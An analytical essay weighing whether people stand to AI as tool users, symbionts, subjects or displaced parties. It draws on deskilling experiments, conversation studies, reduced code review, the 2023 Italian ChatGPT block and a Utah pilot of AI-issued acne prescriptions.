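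Part of that gap came from a flaw in the method. The researchers had excluded anyone who couldn't solve a few of the early problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers, so more weak participants stayed in that group. In the second experiment they tested everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still unlikely to be chance, but the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could have been. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, gave similar results to the first.

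How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mostly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no help. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested to begin with, although they had done about as well as the rest in the first test.

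This is good evidence that relying on AI can make people do worse immediately afterwards, but weak evidence of a lasting loss. The sessions took about 15 minutes, and nobody retested the participants a month later. Participants had no financial incentive to answer correctly, and some may have given up on problems they could solve because they were annoyed at losing the AI. They had also missed some practice, which is different from forgetting what they knew.

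There is some evidence that the effect lasts longer. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others in which secondary-school pupils practised maths with GPT-4 and later did worse without it, though a version that worked more like a tutor did less harm. They also cite an experiment by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework were at a lasting disadvantage. Scientific American raises a similar worry about junior programmers, who may be unable to understand or finish code that AI wrote for them.

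For trained doctors, AI seems to be a tool they can stop using. Learners who let AI do the work may come to depend on it in the way defenders of symbiosis describe, but their dependence doesn't show that they benefit overall.

A civilisation, like the city with its finance officers, can lose a skill by not replacing the people who have it, so we can't infer much about one from either group. The Polish doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and had trained without AI. Doctors who have always worked with AI would be a better test, but there are hardly any yet.

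### Who decides

Hardly anyone can now navigate by the stars, but people with satellite navigation still choose where they are going. *Who's in Charge?* uses this example to distinguish losing a skill from what it calls situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense if their beliefs about the world are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For instance, a man who wants to save a forest might ask AI to write his letter to the council, and then send it even though it gives up half of what he cares about. He could have written a better letter himself, so he hasn't lost the skill, but sending this one doesn't fit his values.

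The researchers, two of whom work for Anthropic, had a program rate 1.5 million conversations between the public and Claude for whether they could lead to one of these results. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's view of reality, found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships, lifestyle or health. Some users asked 50 or 100 times in one conversation what to say to a romantic partner, and seem to have sent the AI's words almost unchanged. A few people later regretted sending messages written by AI, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Other users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

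A rate of one in 1,000 is low for any one user, but a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 such cases daily. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They may have liked being told what to do, or they may not have noticed that anything was wrong, as with the flattering advice that people trusted more.

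The study may overstate harm because it mostly measures what could happen. The program could rarely detect what users did next, so many of the people in the worst conversations may have come to no harm. But the study also treats each conversation separately, which may lead it to understate harm that builds up slowly. Someone who took a little harmless advice every day for ten years, and ended up never deciding anything alone, might not appear in the figures.

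People at work can give up judgement without asking anyone to tell them what to do. At the company that set out to double its output, AI was writing about 90% of the changes by the end, and each reviewer had twice as many to check. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by a program rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer wrote as many comments as before but approved about twice as many changes without commenting.

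The company had asked only for more code, but it also got less scrutiny. So far this has done no obvious damage, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, or the programs do it well. But reversals are a crude measure, and bad software design can take years to cause trouble. The reviewers are in a similar position to the councillors who can still reject the budget but seldom have time to read it.

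Most of these conversations probably fit tool use or delegation, since users ask for help and can ignore the answer. People who call a chatbot "Master" can still close the window, even if they sound like its subjects. The company that runs the chatbot has more power over them than the chatbot does, and a transcript would not record that power. Pettit would call it domination if one company had the means to change the answers in every conversation in a country, even if all those conversations were helpful and honest.

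### When AI stops working

The most direct way to find out how much people depend on AI is to take it away. Liu and colleagues did this in the laboratory, and something similar happened across Italy at the end of March 2023, when the country's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT and OpenAI blocked it there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, of about 8,000 people, the Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. People in Italy also showed more interest in ways to get round the block.

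In their later analysis of more than 36,000 people, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less routine work done. The two analyses differ so much that it is hard to draw a firm conclusion, except that neither found lasting harm. That is consistent with people using ChatGPT as a tool, but it was only four months old, and hardly anyone had had time to forget how to work without it.

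Outages are more recent but less informative. On 10 June 2025 a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers, and ChatGPT was unreliable for much of the day. We know the outage's cause and rough duration, but not how it affected users. They could wait, try another company's chatbot or do the work themselves, and someone who expects a service back by the evening has little reason not to wait.

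Even a careful count of the work lost that day would be a poor guide to how much people would lose if AI disappeared for good. They could relearn old skills, as the translator could, but would have no other supplier in the meantime. No country has lost all its AI since firms began to rely on it for most of their code, so we don't know whether the loss would be larger or smaller than a day's outage suggests.

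## Which tests tell the four descriptions apart

We cannot tell whether people are AI's users, partners or subjects just from how much they would lose without it. A man who would die without his pacemaker is nobody's slave. We can draw six other questions from the arguments so far. Who sets the goals of the arrangement and can change them? Does each party fare better than it would have without the other? Could people leave without losing more than they could bear? Can another party interfere with them unchecked? Would the result suffer if people stopped contributing? And do people and machines reproduce as one unit?

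A writer can easily word questions like these to get the answer about AI they hoped for. One safeguard is to try the questions first on cases where nearly everyone agrees about the answer. A hammer is a tool. A pacemaker patient and an infant are both dependent, but neither is subjugated. A modern country could not function without literacy, yet few people think that writing rules it. A slave is subjugated even if the master is kind. A fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it are symbionts. The American farm horse, which had lost its work by 1960, was displaced. If a question gives the wrong answer about one of these cases, we should change it or drop it.

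### Goals and benefits

Suppose we simply ask whether people set the goals. A carpenter does. A slave does not, even if he does as he likes most days, because his master could put a stop to it tomorrow. But an infant doesn't set any goals either, since his parents decide what he eats and when he goes to bed. The difference is that parents have to decide these things for the child's sake, and a court can take him away if they don't, whereas a master could use his slave for his own purposes. The goals test should therefore allow for representatives:

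*Can the people whom an arrangement affects, or someone who has to act on their behalf, set its goals and change them within a year?*

The slave fails the test because even a kind master doesn't have to act on his behalf. The pacemaker patient passes because his cardiologist has to adjust the device for his benefit. Literate people pass because they choose what to read and write. The test doesn't apply to the fig and the wasp, since neither decides what their association is for. The one-year limit is arbitrary, but the test needs some limit because people can change almost anything in a century.

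The benefit test uses the biologists' stricter comparison, but applies it to how well lives go rather than to numbers of descendants:

*Is each party that can fare well or badly faring better than it would if it had adapted to life without the other?*

The test for mutualism is whether both parties are better off for the relationship, however slightly. A hammer cannot fare well or badly, so the test correctly excludes a carpenter and his hammer. But it can include a slave and his master. Suppose the slave was an abandoned baby who would have died if a slave-owner had not taken him in, as Roman slave-owners sometimes did. Both are better off, so they count as mutualists even though he is still a slave. The test can therefore distinguish mutualism from parasitism, but it can't rule out subjugation.

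It is also hard to apply to the fig. A fig tree without wasps leaves no seeds, but figs might have evolved to use the wind too, as mulberries, which belong to the same family, mostly do. If we can't be sure about a standard example of mutualism, we should expect to answer "unknown" about AI fairly often.

### Leaving, and being left alone

The simplest exit test is whether people could stop using something without losing their health, their home or their living. Carpenters could do without any particular hammer. But some pacemaker patients would die, and so would the infant, and a country that gave up writing would soon have no working hospitals or courts. The test measures only dependence, so by this standard the patients, the infant and the country are all worse off than a slave who could run away and survive.

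It is better to ask whether people could get away from whoever controls the thing they depend on:

*Could people, or someone who has to act on their behalf, change who supplies or controls the arrangement within a year, without those people losing their health, home or living?*

The pacemaker patient can change his cardiologist and could have another company's device fitted, though that would require an operation. Readers can change newspapers. An infant can't choose new parents, but a court can place him with some. The slave correctly fails the exit test, but a slave who could choose among several masters would pass and still be a slave. Passing the test therefore does not show that people are free, though failing it is a warning that somebody may be able to exploit their dependence.

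That requires asking about interference, and the pacemaker is a difficult case here too. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers, which somebody nearby with the right equipment could have reprogrammed. Strangers had the power to harm these patients, but strangers can also push people under trains, and we don't usually say that they dominate us, because the law punishes anyone who does this. Interference therefore has to be more than possible to count as "unchecked".

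Parents interfere with infants all day long, and they have to, because an infant can't make the decisions himself. In Rome, however, a father kept legal power over his children for as long as he lived, so a man of 40 might own nothing in his own name and need his father's permission to marry. That does look like domination, since the son was able to run his own life. The interference test should exclude the infant but include the Roman son:

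*In choices that matter for living well, and that people are able to make for themselves, could another party interfere at will, with nobody in a position to stop or punish it?*

The answer is yes for the slave, even if his master is kind, and no for the hammer, the pacemaker, literacy and the infant. It is also no for the fig and the wasp, since neither has a will.

### Being needed

The contribution test needs a threshold that takes account of cost, because an employer will not keep paying people to prevent mistakes that cost less than their wages:

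*If people stopped contributing, would the result get worse by more than their contribution costs?*

The carpenter, the slave and the wasp all pass this test, and the farm horse of 1960 fails. The pacemaker patient and the infant also fail, because the patient does nothing to help his pacemaker and the infant does no useful work. But neither has been displaced, since each arrangement exists for that person's benefit.

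The goals test explains why the patient and the infant differ from the horse. Somebody has to act on their behalf, but nobody had to run the farm for the horse's sake. We should therefore call people displaced only if they fail both the contribution test and the goals test. This rule also sensibly excludes pensioners in a democracy, who mostly do no paid work but can vote.

The remaining question is whether each new pair gets both its members from an existing pair. The answer is no for the hammer and the pacemaker. It is also no for literacy, since children mostly learn to read from people other than their parents, and the infant is an offspring rather than a partner. The fig and the wasp are symbiotic but fail too, so a reproduction test can't identify symbiosis. Slavery comes closest to passing. In the American South, an enslaved woman's child belonged to her owner, whose own children might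 inherit them both. The two families were in a sense reproducing together, but nobody concludes that they were one organism. Joint reproduction is still the right thing to ask about when deciding whether people and AI have merged, but it doesn't help us choose among the four descriptions.

### What each description implies

"Either" in the table means that the description is compatible with both answers.

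| Test | Tool use | Symbiosis | Subjugation | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals: can people set and change them? | Yes | Either | No, or only by permission | No |
| Benefit: does each party fare better? | People do; the tool has no interests | Both do in mutualism, but not in other forms | Either | Either |
| Exit: could people change who controls it? | Yes | Either | Usually no | Either |
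| Interference: could another party interfere unchecked? | No | Either | Usually yes | Either |
| Contribution: would the result suffer without people? | Yes | Yes, if the machine needs them | Usually yes | No |
| Reproduction (dropped): do they reproduce as one unit? | No | Either | Either | No |

Subjugation gets "usually yes" for interference because people might have to serve ends that were not their own even if no one could interfere with them at will.

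Most of the entries for symbiosis are "either". In the biologists' sense, the claim that we live in symbiosis with AI means little more than that we live closely with it. Mutualism is a more definite claim and could turn out to be false.

Symbiosis can therefore coexist with tool use, subjugation or displacement. Even displaced people could be symbionts. If machines kept feeding people they had no use for, those people would be commensals or parasites. Subjugation and displacement more often come one after the other, because masters usually need their slaves, but the subjects of an oil-rich dictator may suffer both at once. Tool use rules out subjugation and displacement only for the same people in the same decision. Routing software may be a delivery company's tool and also its means of dominating its couriers, so we have to say whose position we are asking about.

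### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults in Utah. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A patient photographs her face from five angles and fills in her medical history. The software then scores her acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The software can't prescribe pills, and it has to turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

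Physicians' oversight is meant to loosen in three stages. At first, two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. After the first 100 patients, the AI sends prescriptions without prior approval, and physicians review all of them weekly. After about 500 patients, they check a monthly sample of at least 10%. These details come mostly from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample, but the office signed the agreement, so its account is probably more reliable.

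For the patient, the goals test has the same result at every stage. She wants clearer skin and can stop whenever she likes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all the parties to sign any change to the company's plan, so the company can't decide on its own to treat something else. It also lets the state end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

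She also passes the exit test, because she can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour or go to a dermatologist, who typically charges $150 to $300 a visit. A year of the app costs about $60, plus the medicine. That suggests she benefits, but it is too early to say whether patients' skin is better than it would have been without the app. Nolla benefits from her subscription, but we have no good reason to think the software benefits, so this is not a mutualism between the patient and the AI.

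Interference is less clear. Nolla is not allowed to sell patients' data or use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. It must report any severe reaction within 24 hours, after which physicians must approve every prescription again. These checks apply at all three stages. But each prescription carries the name of a physician who may never have seen it, and it is uncertain how far the company would share her responsibility. In an earlier Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic used AI to renew prescriptions. Discussing that pilot in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said the courts had not yet had to work this out.

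The Doctronic pilot also shows how well the checks work when people object. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot, but it later removed two drugs from the list. It also required 250 filled prescriptions under close review for each group of medicines, instead of 250 in total. Nolla met the board before starting, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The state and the board, rather than the patients, therefore limit the company's power over its patients.

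Physicians' contribution changes much more. They decide what each of the first 100 patients gets, but from the 101st onwards they only find out afterwards what each patient got. After about the 500th, they never see most prescriptions, although they still treat the patients the software refers to them.

Physicians pass the contribution test if the result would suffer without them. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but we would still need to know how often they were right in the remaining cases, which make up less than 4%. Suppose Nolla had 1,000 patients a month and physicians would disagree with 40 of the prescriptions. If they reviewed only a 10% sample, they would see about four of these. If the other 36 patients got a slightly worse cream, the physicians' time might well be more useful elsewhere, and they would fail the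 contribution test for routine acne.

Rare mistakes matter more. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) confirms that, to reach a later stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", which is a patient it should have refused or referred. A perfect record is reassuring only if enough such patients turn up. If there were 20 among the first 100, a system that missed one in 20 on average would still have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting all of them right. The state asks for hundreds of cases. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had already tested more than 10,000, which helps if those cases resembled the real ones.

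So the patient's position fits tool use, or at least delegation, at all three stages. The answer changes only for physicians, and it changes more at the 101st patient, when they stop deciding, than at the 501st. Even then, physicians have lost a task but are not fully displaced, because the licensing board and the overseeing physician can still influence how the system works.

Much of this depends on the treatment being acne cream. The likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a physician who spots a mistake a week later can tell the patient to stop. If the AI were approving operations, a review a week later would protect only later patients, and the 101st patient would be in a very different position from the 100th. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a use of AI the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that harm would be to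 undo.

### From one patient to a whole society

A patient in Utah can easily stop using Nolla, partly because most people with acne don't use it. Imagine a state where 200,000 people get their acne treatment from AI, and 100 dermatologists can each see 80 patients a week. If 2,000 people gave up the AI at once, the dermatologists could see them all within a week. If a regulator shut it down and all 200,000 needed an appointment, the last of them would wait 25 weeks, even if the dermatologists saw nobody else. If 40 of the dermatologists had retired without being replaced, the wait would be nearly 42 weeks. People can live with acne for that long, but the delay would be dangerous for someone with a melanoma, who would be in the same queue even if they had never used the AI.

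Asking a society's members one at a time therefore can't show that the society passes the exit test. The shortage of doctors is also plausible. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to have retired by 2035, and calls AI a tool for building "a bridge from an old model to a new model". Utah has signed agreements for future pilots with Intermountain and another large health system. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that outside evaluators will take part. If AI fills the gap left by retiring doctors, patients may be much better off than with no one to treat them, but the state will have less reason to train new doctors.

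An agreement like Nolla's lasts one year and can be extended to three at most, while training a dermatologist in the United States takes about eight years after university. Utah could keep its right to end every pilot at once and still be unable to use it if too few dermatologists were left to take over the work, like the city that could reject its budget but had nobody to write another.

A society may also be able to give up AI when its members can't do so individually. A single law firm may be unable to give it up while its rivals keep it, but a legislature could restrict all of them on the same day. The legislature could also fund training that no patient would pay for alone. Whether a society can give up AI therefore depends on how well its members can act together, which doesn't matter when one person is choosing an acne cream.

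The interference test changes because small powers add up. Suppose the software began recommending a $50 mixture each month to people who would have done just as well with something nearly free. Losing up to $600 a year is annoying but hardly domination for one patient, but a million patients would together lose up to $600 million. The company could spend some of that money persuading legislators to leave it alone, and so weaken the checks that made its power over each patient harmless.

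Under the goals test, everyone affected by a system should have a say in it, not just the users who chose it. That includes people who wait longer for a doctor because of it. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 49% of American patients were comfortable with AI deciding their prescriptions if a doctor could overrule it, but only 11% if no doctor was involved. Nolla's patients can always ask for a doctor. If a country let that option disappear because hardly anyone used it, most people would end up with an arrangement that they say they don't want and never chose.

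We should apply the contribution test to each group separately, because an average can hide who has lost influence. A country might need the work of only a tenth of its people. The other nine-tenths would fail the test, and whether they were displaced would depend on whether they could still change what the country did.

A society also differs from the infant and the pacemaker patient because it has no one outside it to look after its interests. The infant passed the goals test because his parents must act on his behalf or risk a court removing him. No outside court can protect humanity as a whole in this way. The goals test for a society should therefore count a representative only if the people it represents can dismiss it. An AI that governed well but that nobody could dismiss would be like the kind master.
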